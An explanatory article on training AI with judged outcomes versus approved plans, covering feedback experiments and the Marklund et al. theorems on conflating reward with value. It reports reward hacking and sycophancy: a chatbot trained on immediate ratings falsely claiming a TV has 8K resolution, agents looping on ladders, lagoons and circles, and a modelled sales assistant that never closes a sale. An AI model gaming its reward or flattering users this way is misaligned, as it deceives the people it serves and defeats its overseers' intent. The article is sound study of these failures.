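# Training AI on judged outcomes or on approved plans and actions

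## What is the difference between judging outcomes and approving actions?

Reinforcement learning trains an AI system by trial and error. The system acts and receives a score, and training makes the behaviour that earned a high score more likely. In chess, the rules determine the score. Most of the work that people want from AI has no such rules, so people score it themselves or give examples of their judgements, from which a second program learns to score. This is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, and chatbot developers use it routinely. The evaluator is the person or AI system that gives the judgement.

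In outcome feedback, an evaluator judges the results an AI brought about, whatever steps led to them. In approval feedback, the evaluator judges a plan, an action or a step of reasoning without seeing its later consequences.

Suppose an AI advises a shop owner who wants to keep her customers. In January it proposes two plans, discounts for returning customers and faster delivery. She rates the discounts 8 out of 10 and the delivery 5. The shop then tries the plans on two similar groups of customers, one plan for each group. A year later, 40% of the customers with discounts are still buying, compared with 55% of those with faster delivery. Her January ratings were approval feedback. Her judgment of the two percentages is outcome feedback, and it ranks faster delivery above discounts. Her goal, which she wanted for its own sake, was to keep customers, and that has not changed. Discounts were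 a means, which she wanted because she believed they would lead to the goal. Her mistake was in that belief, which was part of her theory of what works (her beliefs about which actions lead to which results).

### States, rewards and value

A few technical terms help state the difference precisely. A state is the situation in which the AI has to choose, here the shop's sales, stock and complaints at the start of a month. An action is what the AI does in that state, such as recommending discounts. The policy is the rule the AI uses to choose an action in each state, and training means changing that rule. A trajectory is a sequence of states and actions, such as the shop's whole year, and a partial trajectory is a finite piece of one, such as the spring.

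Reward is the score for one step, and return is the sum of the rewards over a trajectory. Suppose each step is one month, and the reward is zero until December, when it equals the percentage of customers who stayed. The year with faster delivery then has a return of 55, and the year with discounts has a return of 40. Value is the expected return from a given state onward. In February, the shop with faster delivery has earned no reward, but its state already has a value of 55 if the year's figures match what should have been expected. Advantage is the expected return after an action minus the value of the state, so it measures how much better or worse the action is than what the policy does on average in that state. If the policy always recommends faster delivery, which is the best action here, then recommending delivery has an advantage of 0 and recommending discounts has an advantage of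 −15.

The owner could not see any of these numbers in January, and no reward had arrived yet. Her ratings of 8 and 5 were in effect forecasts of value, based on her own theory of what works. A developer who uses them as rewards in training is using forecasts where results should be used.

### Three choices that people run together

"Human feedback" covers much more than the contrast between outcomes and approval. In *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning*, Metz, Lindner and colleagues (2024) surveyed 141 papers and sorted feedback along nine dimensions, arguing that earlier work conflated different concepts and levels. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) adopts an earlier version of their scheme, whose attributes include granularity (the size of the piece the evaluator judges) and intent (whether the evaluator means to evaluate, instruct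 or describe). The contrast between outcomes and approval depends mostly on what the evaluator judges, when they judge it, and how training then uses the score.

A judge can assess an AI's results or its actions. Researchers who train language models to reason distinguish these as outcome rewards and process rewards. In the notation of *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an outcome reward is 1 if a checker accepts the final answer and 0 if it does not, while a process reward is a sum, r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T, with one score for each step of the reasoning. A single score at the end is sparse and doesn't show which step went wrong. Scores for each step do show this, but as *VeriGate* (2026) points out, they usually come from a learned model, which can be biased and which the system being trained can learn to exploit.

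Approving actions is sometimes harder than judging outcomes. *Process Reward Models Meet Planning* (2026) describes outcome evaluation as simpler to implement for language models. In mathematics, for example, comparing an answer with an answer key is quicker than reading forty lines of working. In the shop example, approval is quicker because a rating takes a minute, while the result takes a year to arrive.

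Timing is a separate matter, because an evaluator can judge the same advice before or after its consequences are known. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) call these foresight and hindsight, and tested the difference with a shopping chatbot. The chatbot could see a full table of product features, but the shopper could not. The researchers trained one version on ratings given at the end of the conversation and another on ratings given after the evaluator had learned something about how the purchase turned out. In training, a large language model played both the shopper and the evaluator. The version trained on immediate ratings began telling shoppers what they hoped to hear, for instance that a television had 8K resolution when it did not.

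Then 200 people tried the two versions. They chatted, decided whether to buy, and rated the service. Buyers then learned whether their item met their requirement. Everyone rated the service again, and the buyers chose whether to keep or return the item.

| Ratings used in training | Rating at once (1 to 5) | Rating in hindsight (1 to 5) | Regret rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate | 3.74 | 2.65 | 64% |
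| Hindsight | 3.69 | 3.71 | 23% |

At the first rating, the two chatbots were almost impossible to tell apart, so an evaluator who stopped there would have had no reason to prefer the honest one.

During training, Liang and colleagues had a model simulate the outcome and the evaluator judge the simulation, so no one had to wait for real consequences. They argue that the simulator's errors do not depend on what the chatbot told the shopper, so the chatbot is not rewarded for an overly positive description. That seems right, but the hindsight in their experiment was a fact on a product sheet, which a simulator can hardly get wrong. A simulator of customer loyalty would need a theory of what keeps customers, and that theory might well be wrong in the same way as the owner's.

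The remaining choice is how to use the score. Ordinary reinforcement learning passes it back to earlier actions. It trains the AI to choose actions that maximise r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …, where r₁ is the reward for the present step, r₂, r₃ and so on are later rewards, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes distant rewards count for less. With γ at 0.99 a month, the 55 that arrives in December is worth about 49 to the advice given in January, and the 40 is worth about 36, so the AI learns to recommend delivery. Myopic training keeps only r₁, so an action gets no credit for later rewards.

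Myopic training on monthly outcomes would teach the shop's adviser nothing, since January's reward is zero whichever plan it recommends. Somebody else has to judge how each plan will affect later months. In *MONA*, a method from Google DeepMind, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) add to the immediate reward an overseer's estimate of how much the action improves future prospects. They insist that this estimate must not depend on observing what the action led to. If it did, the AI would again have a reason to influence those later observations in its own favour, which makes reward hacking possible. Reward hacking means getting a high score in a way the designers would reject if they understood it.

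Their condition also shows why the term "process reward" is ambiguous. Some methods automatically score a reasoning step by how often it leads to a correct final answer. That score is attached to a step but based on outcomes, so it is not approval feedback in the sense used here.

The three choices combine fairly freely, as the shop owner's options show.

| What the owner does | What she judges | When | What training does with the score |
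|---|---|---|---|
| Rates a plan in January | The act | Before the consequences | Applies it to that advice alone |
| Rates each month's advice as it comes | The act | Before the consequences | Adds up the year's ratings and credits earlier advice with later ones |
| Counts the remaining customers in December | The result | After the consequences | Passes it back to all the year's advice |
| Rereads January's advice in December, with the figures beside it | The act, in the light of its result | After the consequences | Applies it to that advice alone |

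The two kinds of January rating look alike to the owner but can train very different advisers. If later ratings count towards earlier advice, the AI can gain by saying things in January that make her easier to please in June. It has no such incentive if each rating counts only towards the advice being rated, though it can still gain by flattering her in January.

### What to want and how to get it

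An old rule in reinforcement learning is that the reward should specify what the designer wants achieved, not how to achieve it. The field's standard textbook gives the example of chess, where the designer should reward the program for winning rather than for taking pieces or controlling the centre of the board. A program rewarded for taking pieces might learn to take them even when that loses it the game. Advice on how to achieve the goal belongs in the program's initial policy or initial value estimates.

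The owner's hunch about discounts has some value, and an AI adviser could start from it by recommending discounts at first. As returns of 40 and 55 came in, training would correct the hunch, as long as the AI sometimes tried delivery too. But if the hunch were built into the reward, training couldn't correct it, because discounts would keep earning 8 however many customers left.

The rule assumes that the designer can write the reward down. Leike, Krueger and colleagues addressed the case where nobody can in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, a 2018 research agenda from DeepMind. In their proposal, a program called a reward model learns from a user's feedback on the AI's behaviour to predict what the user would favour, which they call learning the "What?". At the same time, the AI's policy learns the "How?" by ordinary reinforcement learning against the reward model's scores,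 so the user need not judge every action.

Much of Leike and colleagues' case rests on credit assignment, the problem of working out which past actions deserve credit for a result. A user who judges only outcomes can leave that problem to the AI, but one who gives feedback on value or advantage has to solve it herself, so she has to know roughly how to do the task well. They expected this requirement to limit performance. Elsewhere in the agenda, they give the 37th move of a game by AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, as an example of the creative solutions they want from machine learning. No human would have recommended the move, and it turned the game in AlphaGo's favour. An evaluator approving moves one at a time would presumably have rated it poorly.

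They assumed that for many tasks it is easier to evaluate an outcome than to produce the right behaviour, but acknowledged exceptions. A yes-or-no answer, for instance, can be as hard to check as to produce, unless the user also asks for an explanation. They also discussed two myopic methods, TAMER and COACH, in which a person scores each action as it happens, and noted that someone could teach a robot a backflip this way without being able to do one. With these methods, however, the person has to do all the looking ahead and is responsible for avoiding long-term harm. Others have argued for the opposite approach, including Paul Christiano, who proposed approval-directed agents, and the research organisation Ought, which argued for supervising process.

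The "What?" and the "How?" are harder to separate in an evaluator's judgement than on a diagram. A reward model trained on judgements that include the owner's 8 and 5 will learn that discounts are good. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) gives the example of Alice, who picks vegetables over ice cream. She may like the taste, or she may dislike it and care about her health. An assistant that sees only her choice cannot tell which, so it cannot tell whether to offer her more vegetables or a healthier ice cream.

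### Ouchi's two questions

Managers have long faced the same choice with people. Ouchi (1979) observed in *A Conceptual Framework for the Design of Organizational Control Mechanisms* that managers can monitor work only by measuring employees' behavior or the results of that behavior. Which measure is usable depends on whether the manager can measure the result and whether anyone knows how the work produces it.

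In a factory that makes tin cans, the process is perfectly understood. If every worker and machine follows the prescribed steps, the cans will be good, so a supervisor can watch the work and doesn't need to inspect the cans. By contrast, nobody can write down the rules for choosing next season's dresses for a women's fashion boutique. The shop instead judges its buyers by their results, which it can measure through each buyer's sales, profit margins, stock turnover and markdowns on leftover dresses.

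The Apollo moon programme could have used either method, because its engineers could specify every step and easily tell whether the capsule had come back. Ouchi says that the cheaper method should be used in such a case. A single failure would have cost so much that the programme had hundreds of ground controllers watch each step. Even a clear, measurable outcome is not much use for learning if the failures are unacceptable.

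A corporate research laboratory can't rely on either judging outcomes or approving actions. No rules of behaviour lead reliably to discoveries, and it may take up to fifty years to recognise what a discovery was worth. Such organisations rely instead on what Ouchi calls clan control. They select people whose long training has already given them the right values, and maintain those values through seminars, society meetings and journal articles.

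The shop belongs with the boutique, with the added problem that its figures arrive a year late. The owner may not see this, because Ouchi's second question is about knowledge, and being confident in a wrong theory feels the same as knowing. An owner who is sure that discounts keep customers will supervise her adviser as if she were running the tin-can factory.

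## What do people judge when they are asked for feedback?

When a developer shows an evaluator two pieces of an AI's behaviour and asks which is better, the evaluator can compare their results or the quality of the choices. These comparisons give different answers when a sensible choice has not yet led to a good result, or when a foolish one has led to a good result by luck. Most methods that learn from human feedback assume that people compare results. Researchers have tested this assumption in several experiments since 2015, using dogs, delivery vans and cars on a screen, and people seem to judge choices more than results.

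### A biscuit as a comment

In *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments*, Ho, Littman and colleagues (2015) asked what a person means by giving a dog a biscuit. One hypothesis is that the owner means it as an incentive, expecting the dog to want biscuits and do whatever brings more of them. The other is that the owner means it as a comment, to tell the dog that what it just did was right.

The two hypotheses imply different learners. A learner that maximises reward values an action by the feedback it earns at once plus the feedback it can collect afterwards, discounted by γ. A learner that reads feedback as comments tries to work out which policy the teacher has in mind. It starts with a probability for each possible target policy π* and updates it by Bayes' rule:

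P(π* | history) ∝ P(π*) × P(f₁ | s₁, a₁, π*) × P(f₂ | s₂, a₂, π*) × …

Here f₁ is the teacher's feedback on the first action, a₁, which the learner took in state s₁. A reward for an action makes every policy that includes that action more probable. This learner does not try to collect rewards.

The researchers built a task in which these learners would behave differently. A dog starts in the bottom left corner of a three-by-three grid. A path runs up the left side and along the top to a house in the top right corner, and a garden fills the other four squares. The teacher wants the dog to reach the house by the path. Thirty-nine people, recruited online, watched 24 single moves, each by a different dog. They responded to each move on a slider that ran from a mild electric shock (−1) through scolding, doing nothing and praise to treats (+1).

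The dog can walk in a loop, going up the path, along the top, down through the garden and back to where it started. A teacher who comments on each step will reward four of the six steps (three along the path and one for leaving the garden) and punish the other two. The whole loop earned +1.20 on average, so a dog that wanted rewards would keep circling and never go into the house.

Ho, Cushman and colleagues (2019), in *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements*, analysed these data further and added new experiments. They found that 36 of the 39 participants had created at least one profitable loop. A mistake about what dogs like is unlikely to explain this, because 35 of the 39 also said that a dog would prefer two scoldings followed by four praises to nothing.

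Fifteen participants rewarded correct steps and punished incorrect ones, as the comment hypothesis predicts. Another 16 rewarded any step onto the path, even one that led away from the house, a pattern neither hypothesis predicts. This second group may have been teaching "stay on the path" before teaching the rest.

Ho and colleagues also tested whether the type of feedback mattered, since a biscuit is a more obvious incentive than praise. In this test, 40 new participants could give only physical feedback (shock, tap, rub, biscuit) and another 40 could give only verbal feedback. Loops appeared in the responses of 36 people in the physical group and 35 in the verbal group.

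Perhaps teachers use feedback as comments at first and as incentives later. To test this, the researchers had 37 people train a single dog that improved on a fixed schedule, whatever feedback it got. When the dog walked the loop on the last day, people still gave it +0.67 in total. In a longer version with 41 people, the dog behaved perfectly for seven days before walking the loop. By then the rewards had shrunk so much that the loop's total was no longer distinguishable from zero. This is the paper's best evidence for the incentive hypothesis, since a teacher managing incentives would cut the rewards for intermediate steps. Ho and colleagues reply that such a teacher could easily have made the loop's total clearly negative, and that people were still rewarding the intermediate steps.

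Finally, they ran three studies, each with 180 people, in which participants trained programs that actually learned from the feedback. Some of the programs maximised reward, and others treated feedback as comments. Both kinds learned to stay on the path, but people could reliably get only the second kind to enter the house. The reward-maximisers were able to learn the task, since simulated teachers who rewarded only arrival and punished wrong turns trained all of them successfully. The human teachers watched the reward-maximisers pace up and down but did not cut the rewards that caused it. People had less success with programs that were better at maximising reward. Replacing the dog with a four-year-old boy, who had to reach the bathroom without muddying a white carpet, made little difference.

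All these learners were virtual, and the participants knew it. That weakens the studies as evidence about how people raise children or train pets, but someone who trains an AI is in much the same position as the participants. In a related study of punishment between people, *Punishment*, Sarin, Ho and colleagues found that people expect a punishment that sends a message but imposes no loss on the offender to work as well as one that does impose a loss.

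### Why later rewards should count for little

Knox and Stone, who had earlier developed the myopic method TAMER, found the same loops in their engineering work. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward* (2012), they studied programs that learned from human reward in tasks with a goal to reach. Trainers tended to give more positive reward than negative, so a program that counted later rewards almost in full could gain more by going round in circles than by finishing. They concluded that in such tasks the program has to discount later rewards heavily.

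A small calculation shows why. Suppose the dog is one square from the house. Going in earns a treat worth 1 and ends the day. Pacing on the path earns praise worth 0.5 at every step, as it would from a teacher who rewards any step onto the path. Pacing for ever is then worth

0.5 + 0.5γ + 0.5γ² + … = 0.5 / (1 − γ)

Pacing is worth more than 1 whenever γ is above 0.5. With γ at 0.9, it is worth 5, so the dog stays outside. With γ at 0.2, it is worth about 0.63, so the dog goes in.

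When γ is 0, the value of an action is just the feedback on that action, and Ho and colleagues point out that the two kinds of learner then agree. This is because the teacher has already looked ahead. She praises a step up the path because it leads to the house, so a learner that also adds up the later praise counts the future twice.

### Return or regret?

Dog trainers score single steps, but developers more often show an evaluator two partial trajectories and ask which is better. They then look for a reward function that would explain the answers, which requires a model of how rewards lead to choices. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues compared the usual model with one of their own in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022).

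The usual model uses partial return, the sum of the rewards within the piece. If R(σ) is the partial return of a partial trajectory σ, the probability that a person prefers σ₁ to σ₂ is

P(σ₁ preferred) = logistic(R(σ₁) − R(σ₂))

The logistic function, 1 / (1 + e^(−x)), turns a difference of 0 into a probability of 50% and a large positive difference into one near 100%.

Their alternative uses regret, which measures how far the behaviour fell short of the best possible behaviour. When actions have certain effects, it is

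regret(σ) = V*(start) − [R(σ) + V*(end)]

P(σ₁ preferred) = logistic(regret(σ₂) − regret(σ₁))

V* is the value of a state if the AI acts as well as possible from then on. When outcomes depend partly on chance, regret is instead the sum of how much worse each action was than the best one available, regardless of what happened next. A person who judges by regret thinks buying a lottery ticket was a mistake even if it won, while one who judges by partial return prefers the winning ticket.

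Suppose a van has to reach a goal five squares away and each move has a reward of −1, so V* at the start is −5. In one partial trajectory the van makes two moves towards the goal, and in the other it makes two moves away from it.

| | Towards the goal | Away from the goal |
|---|---|---|
| Partial return | −2 | −2 |
| Squares left to the goal | 3 | 7 |
| V* at the end | −3 | −7 |
| Regret | −5 − (−2 − 3) = 0 | −5 − (−2 − 7) = 4 |

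The partial-return model predicts that people will be evenly split. The regret model predicts that about 98% will prefer the van that drives towards the goal, which seems much more likely. The shop is an extreme case because every piece of its year that ends before December has a partial return of zero. An owner who judged only the results within such a piece would have no basis for feedback on it.

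Knox and colleagues tested the models on a larger map, where a delivery van earned 50 points for reaching its destination and lost 50 for hitting a sheep. Road surfaces, coins and roadblocks added or subtracted a point or two. Participants first learned the rules, with the points expressed as dollars, and drove the van themselves. Each participant then compared 40 to 50 pairs of short routes. After removing those who had misunderstood the task, the researchers had 1,812 preferences from 50 people.

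They scored each model by its prediction loss, which is lower when the model gives a higher probability to the choices people made. Guessing scored 0.69, partial return 0.62 and regret 0.57, which correspond roughly to typical probabilities of 50%, 54% and 57% for the actual choice. The regret model predicts better, but it leaves most of the variation in people's choices unexplained. A separate check supports the model's main idea. Among pairs with the same difference in partial return, people still tended to prefer the route that left the van better placed.

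It may even be fortunate that people don't judge only the results within each piece, because such judgements can omit information a developer needs. If 2 is added to every reward in the small example, each move earns a point instead of losing one. Both partial trajectories have the same length, so the difference between their returns doesn't change, and neither do the predicted answers. But the best policy is now to avoid the goal and drive around for ever. A similar problem arises with risk, for example when a gamble wins 11 points or loses 10 with equal probability and the safe option gives 0. Someone who consistently ranks results will put the win first, the safe option second and the loss last. They would give the same ranking if the win were only 9 points, although the gamble would then lose points on average. Knox and colleagues proved that unlimited preferences based on regret would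 always reveal which policies are best, while preferences based on partial return sometimes would not.

### What the evaluator believes about the AI

The regret model makes the strong assumption that the evaluator can recognise the best behaviour. The people in the van experiment had been taught the rules and could see the map, but the shop owner has only her theory of what works. The bootstrapped-return model of Marklund and Van Roy (2024) allows for such limited knowledge by using the future return that the evaluator expects, which may be wrong.

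The evaluator also has to estimate how well the AI will act later. In *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025) give the example of a car that can take a short road along a cliff or a longer road inland. The cliff road is better for an excellent driver and much worse for a clumsy one. They therefore replaced the best possible policy in the regret model with the policy the evaluator believes the AI will follow.

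They tested whether such beliefs affect preferences by asking people to compare videos from a driving simulator. One group first watched a car obey the traffic laws and overtake safely. A second group watched it drift across lanes and crash, and a third saw no introductory video. Everyone then compared 15 pairs of clips of legal driving. In each pair, one car drove faster with less room for error and the other drove more cautiously.

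Of the 259 participants, 146 passed the attention checks, and the researchers analysed 46 in each group. People who had seen the crash had a stronger preference for cautious driving than people who had seen the good driver (p = 0.015). The effect size, Cliff's delta, was 0.31, which is conventionally small. If we picked one person at random from each group, the one who had seen the crash would be 31 percentage points more likely than the other to have the stronger preference for caution.

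This is decent evidence that an introduction can change preferences, but weaker evidence about why. The group that saw no introductory video did not differ significantly from either of the other groups, and the analysis used only answers given with extremely high confidence. Seeing a crash might also make people more careful about driving in general, whatever they think of this car. To address this, Dandekar and colleagues asked the two groups that had watched a video what the car still needed to learn, and had GPT-4 rate the replies. People who had seen the crash did think less of the car's driving, but that doesn't establish that this opinion changed their preferences.

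An evaluator's beliefs about an agent affect training even if the evaluator's goal never changes. Dandekar and colleagues trained simulated agents that acted randomly some fraction of the time, using preferences from simulated evaluators with different beliefs about that fraction. When the agent never acted randomly, its average return was 7.92 if the evaluator knew this and 3.47 if the evaluator thought half its actions were random. When half its actions were random, its average return was −7.36 if the evaluator knew this and −8.45 if the evaluator thought none were. The correct belief gave the best result at three of the four noise levels they tried. At the fourth, where the agent acted randomly 10% of the time, it did better when the evaluator assumed it never acted randomly.

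### Can evaluators learn to judge only results?

If people naturally judge choices, a developer could try asking them to judge differently. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) tried this with the delivery van in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*. They wanted to change how people turned the van's rewards into preferences, without changing the rewards. In each experiment, one group received an intervention meant to make them judge by partial return, another received one meant to make them judge by regret, and a control group received neither.

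The most direct intervention displayed the partial return or the regret beside each route. In practice a developer couldn't do this, because it requires knowing the reward function that the feedback is supposed to reveal. Another intervention trained people to calculate one of the two quantities and choose routes by it, with practice questions and corrections. Those who learned partial return were told to ignore whether the van looked likely to score more later. In a follow-up, people had this training with the van and then judged routes in a space game with different rewards.

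The lightest intervention changed only the question. The control group answered "Which path do you prefer?" To encourage judgement by partial return, the researchers asked "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" To encourage judgement by regret, they asked "Which path reflects better decision-making?"

The table gives the share of choices that agreed with each rule, first in the control group and then in the group the researchers were steering towards that rule.

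| Intervention | People per group | Agreement with partial return | Agreement with regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Displaying the number | 39 to 43 | 48.6% → 75.3% | 55.9% → 75.8% |
| Training | 10 | 53.7% → 75.5% | 68.8% → 75.4% |
| Training, then a different game | 10 | 60.0% → 86.3% | 72.9% → 72.6% |
| Changing the question | 9 | 54.8% → 65.2% | 69.9% → 68.7% |

In every control group, people's choices agreed with regret more often than with partial return, which fits the earlier finding. The interventions moved people towards partial return by 10 to 27 percentage points. They moved people less towards regret, partly because people were already closer to it. In the space game, people also found it harder to work out regret and to stay focused.

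The groups in the last three rows had only nine or ten people each, who made several hundred choices between them. The significance tests treat each choice as a separate observation, so the smaller differences deserve little trust. The researchers also discarded data from 33 of the 60 people in the question experiment because they failed checks of understanding or attention, so a developer who rewrites a question for ordinary evaluators may see a smaller effect.

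People can follow a rule without agreeing with it. After the training experiment, participants rated how often they agreed with the rule they had learned, on a scale from 1 to 7. The rating was 4.2 in the group that learned to use partial return and 6.3 in the group that learned to use regret. Judging by partial return also did not reliably help the AI. In that experiment, reward functions learned from the partial-return group's choices performed relatively poorly, which Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute to gaps in what can be learned from such preferences.

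People's judgments were harder to influence when chance was involved. In another version, the map had tunnels that sent the van to a random exit, so a good decision could end badly. The researchers asked one group "Which path do you prefer to start with?", hoping that people would judge paths by where the van ended up, including any luck. The wording didn't significantly move people towards judging that way, but it did move them significantly towards judging by regret, which ignores luck.

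So evaluators can be led to judge mostly by results, but the successes came in games where people knew the value of every coin and roadblock and only had to add up a few moves. Even when the total was displayed beside each route, about a quarter of the choices did not follow it. The total also covered only what had happened so far. A shop owner who learned to judge February's advice by February's results would no longer rely on her theory of what works, but she would also overlook whether her customers were going to stay.

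A developer can get closer to having evaluators judge only results by changing what they see. Knox and colleagues note that partial return and regret give identical predictions when two trajectories start in the same state, run to the end of the task and involve no chance. The evaluator then has nothing left to forecast. This is nearly true for the owner in December, when she compares the customers who stayed under each plan. Her beliefs can still affect her judgement if she decides that discounts were the right choice and failed because of bad luck.

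## What goes wrong when approval of a means is used as a goal?

People's feedback usually reflects what they expect an action to lead to. If a training method treats that feedback as a measure of what the action has already achieved, the AI can learn to pursue the evaluator's means as if they were her goals. Often this does little harm, and it can even help, because rewarding the means gives the AI something to learn from before it has reached the goal. But Marklund and colleagues showed that it can also lead to the worst possible behaviour, even when the evaluator is completely right about what works.

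If Alice dislikes vegetables and chose them over ice cream only for her health, they have low reward but high value for her. An assistant that mistakes the value for reward will keep cooking them, which is a fairly small loss. The loss becomes large when the AI can repeat the means any number of times but can reach the goal only rarely.

### A sale that never closes

Marklund and colleagues' main example has three states and two actions, "move" and "stay", and can be illustrated with an AI sales assistant. In the waiting state, the shop is empty, and each minute has a reward of 0. If the assistant tries to attract a customer, one arrives with a small probability ε each minute. In the middle state, the assistant is talking to the customer, and each minute has a reward of −1. It can close the sale or keep talking. A sale has a reward of M, and afterwards the shop is empty again. The owner wants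 the highest average reward per minute over the long run.

Let M be 20 and ε be 0.01, so a customer takes 100 minutes to arrive on average. An assistant that closes every sale spends about 102 minutes on each cycle, 100 of them waiting, one talking and one on the sale. Each cycle earns 20 − 1 = 19, or about 0.19 a minute, and no policy does better.

The owner correctly believes that talking to customers leads to sales. Suppose the reward used in training (the proxy) therefore gives +1 for each minute of talking, although the true reward for that minute is −1.

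| Policy | Proxy reward per minute | True reward per minute |
|---|---|---|
| Close every sale | 21 / 102 ≈ 0.21 | 19 / 102 ≈ 0.19 |
| Keep the first customer talking for ever | 1 | −1 |

Training on the proxy produces an assistant that never sells anything. Its true average of −1 is the lowest any policy can get, below the 0 that an assistant would get by doing nothing. Even the proxy rewards a sale twenty times as much as a minute of talk, but the assistant can talk every minute and can make only one sale every 102 minutes.

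The mistaken reward doesn't need to be as high as 1. If it is x, endless talking earns x a minute, and closing every sale earns ε(x + 20) / (1 + 2ε). Talking wins when

x > 20ε / (1 + ε)

With ε at 0.01, the threshold is about 0.2, and it rises when customers arrive more often. At ε = 1/15, the value Marklund and colleagues use to draw their example, a cycle takes only 17 minutes and the threshold is 1.25. A mistaken reward of 1 is then harmless, because closing every sale earns 21 / 17 ≈ 1.24 a minute by the proxy, more than the 1 a minute from talking. A mistaken reward of exactly 1 causes the failure only when ε is below 1/19.

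### How much conflation is too much?

Marklund and colleagues call the mixing of reward and value conflation. If r is the true reward of each state and V* is its value under the best policy, then a proxy r̂ conflates them when

c·r̂ + k = (1 − β)·r + β·V*

for some positive number c, some number k, and some β above 0 and up to 1. The numbers c and k only rescale and shift the proxy, which doesn't change which policy it favours. The important number is β, the degree of conflation. At β = 1, the proxy is simply the value.

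The shop in this example never closes, so the sum of future rewards would be infinite. Instead, a state's value here is how much more than the long-run average the AI can expect to earn from that state onward. The values below use M = 20 and ε = 0.01, with the waiting state set to 0.

| State | True reward | Value | Proxy with β = 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Talking to a customer | −1 | 18.6 | 0.96 |
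| Sale | 20 | 19.8 | 19.98 |

Talking has a high value because a customer who is already in the shop saves the assistant a 100-minute wait, and each minute is worth about 0.186. Mixing in a tenth of that value changes the reward for talking from −1 to nearly 1 but hardly changes the reward for a sale.

In this case the failure starts at a β of about 6%. At ε = 1/15 it starts at about 13%. When ε is small, the condition for failure is roughly β > ε + 1/M, so less conflation is tolerable as the goal becomes rarer and more valuable. If a sale were worth 1,000 and a customer came once in 1,000 minutes, a β of 0.2% would be too much. The paper's first theorem shows that for any degree of conflation, however small, the policy that is best by the proxy gets the worst possible true reward if M is large enough and ε is small enough.

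### Correct answers that teach the wrong reward

A reward learned from people's choices can contain a lot of conflation. Marklund and colleagues' second theorem gives conditions under which a standard method for learning such a reward learns only value.

Suppose an evaluator compares pairs of one-minute clips that start from the same state. She judges by bootstrapped return, which means that she counts the reward within the clip plus the value she expects from its final state. If both clips start in state s₀ and they end in states s₁ and s₂, the probability that she prefers the first is

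logistic([r(s₀) + V(s₁)] − [r(s₀) + V(s₂)]) = logistic(V(s₁) − V(s₂))

The reward within the clips cancels, so her answer depends only on where they end. The learning program treats her answers as comparisons of the clips' total rewards, so it can fit them only by setting r̂(s₁) − r̂(s₂) equal to V(s₁) − V(s₂). If the comparisons link every state to every other, directly or through a chain, then with unlimited data r̂ equals V plus a constant.

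In the shop, the evaluator prefers a minute that ends in a sale to one that ends with the customer still talking 77% of the time, because the sale's value is higher by about 1.2. She also prefers a minute that ends with a customer in the shop to one that ends with the shop empty. Both judgements are right. But the learned rewards are 0 for waiting, 18.6 for talking and 19.8 for a sale, so endless talking gives a reward of 18.6 a minute, while closing every sale gives less than 0.4. The trained assistant therefore keeps talking, even though the evaluator usually preferred the sale. With this much conflation, the failure also occurs at ε = 1/15. A third theorem shows that in this example it occurs at any ε below 1 once M is above a threshold, which is about 1.01 when ε is 0.01.

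More answers of the same kind would not help, since the theorem already assumes unlimited data. Longer clips should help somewhat, because more of each judgement then depends on reward already received. Marklund and colleagues expect the method to learn a mixture of reward and value from longer clips. They argue that the failure would persist, though they prove it only for the short clips.

The second theorem holds for whatever values the evaluator has in mind, including wrong ones such as the shop owner's high opinion of discounts.

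### Where this is likely to happen

The problem can arise in an environment with two kinds of states. States of the first kind, like the sale, have a high reward, but the AI cannot visit them often. States of the second kind, like the conversation, have a low reward but a high value, and the AI can visit them as often as it likes. Marklund and colleagues expect the problem to arise in many environments with both kinds, but they have proved it only for the three-state example. They also think their formula is probably too strict for real settings, where a learned reward is unlikely to be an exact blend of reward and value.

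*Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, 2018) describes programs trained to play nine Atari games with a reward model learned from comparisons of 1.7-second clips. In Montezuma's Revenge, the player has to use a ladder on the way to a key. One program climbed to the top rung and stayed there. Its reward from the model kept rising while its score in the game collapsed.

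This has the same pattern as the endless conversation, but it is weak evidence about evaluators. The comparisons used to train that reward model came from a program that looked only at the game's score within each clip, so the reward for the ladder did not come from anyone's forecast. Ibarz and colleagues blame imprecise timing. A comparison shows which clip was better but not which moment earned the points, so the reward model can assign reward to the moments leading up to them. They also found that such exploits persisted only when they froze the reward model and trained a new program against it. When feedback continued during training, the evaluator could mark down exploits as they appeared. *Reward Learning* (Van Roy, 2025) also recommends that an AI keep learning about the reward while it acts, especially when a mistake would be serious.

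Other runs in the Atari study used human evaluators, and these are better evidence that people reward means. The evaluators were told to judge only the outcome visible in each clip, but in Pong and Breakout they gave priority to hitting the ball over scoring points. As a result, the program could sometimes gain by dropping the ball and collecting an easy hit after the restart. In games that required a lot of exploration, the evaluator preferred clips in which the program seemed to be making progress. This produced what Ibarz and colleagues call "reward pits", in which the program repeated fruitless movements. Feedback continued throughout these runs, so continued feedback is not a complete cure. Rewarding means did not always hurt. In Beamrider, the program did better with human feedback than with feedback based on the score, probably because the evaluator gave useful hints, the researchers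 think.

Designers who write a reward by hand can also mistake a means for the goal. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes a program trained to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing game that gives points for hitting targets along the route but none for progress round the course. The program found a lagoon where it could turn in a circle and hit three targets each time they reappeared. Its boat caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, yet it scored 20% more on average than human players. The reward was the game's own score rather than an evaluator's approval, but the targets were a means of drawing players round the course, and the program could collect them without finishing.

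An older case comes from Randløv and Alstrøm's 1998 account of their experiment with a simulated bicycle, quoted in Klassen's lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (2016). They rewarded the program for riding towards a goal and did not punish it for riding away. It rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point, collecting reward on the part of each circle that headed towards the goal. A shop adviser could similarly collect reward by annoying customers and then apologising if the owner rewarded it for every complaint it resolved and deducted nothing when a new complaint arose.

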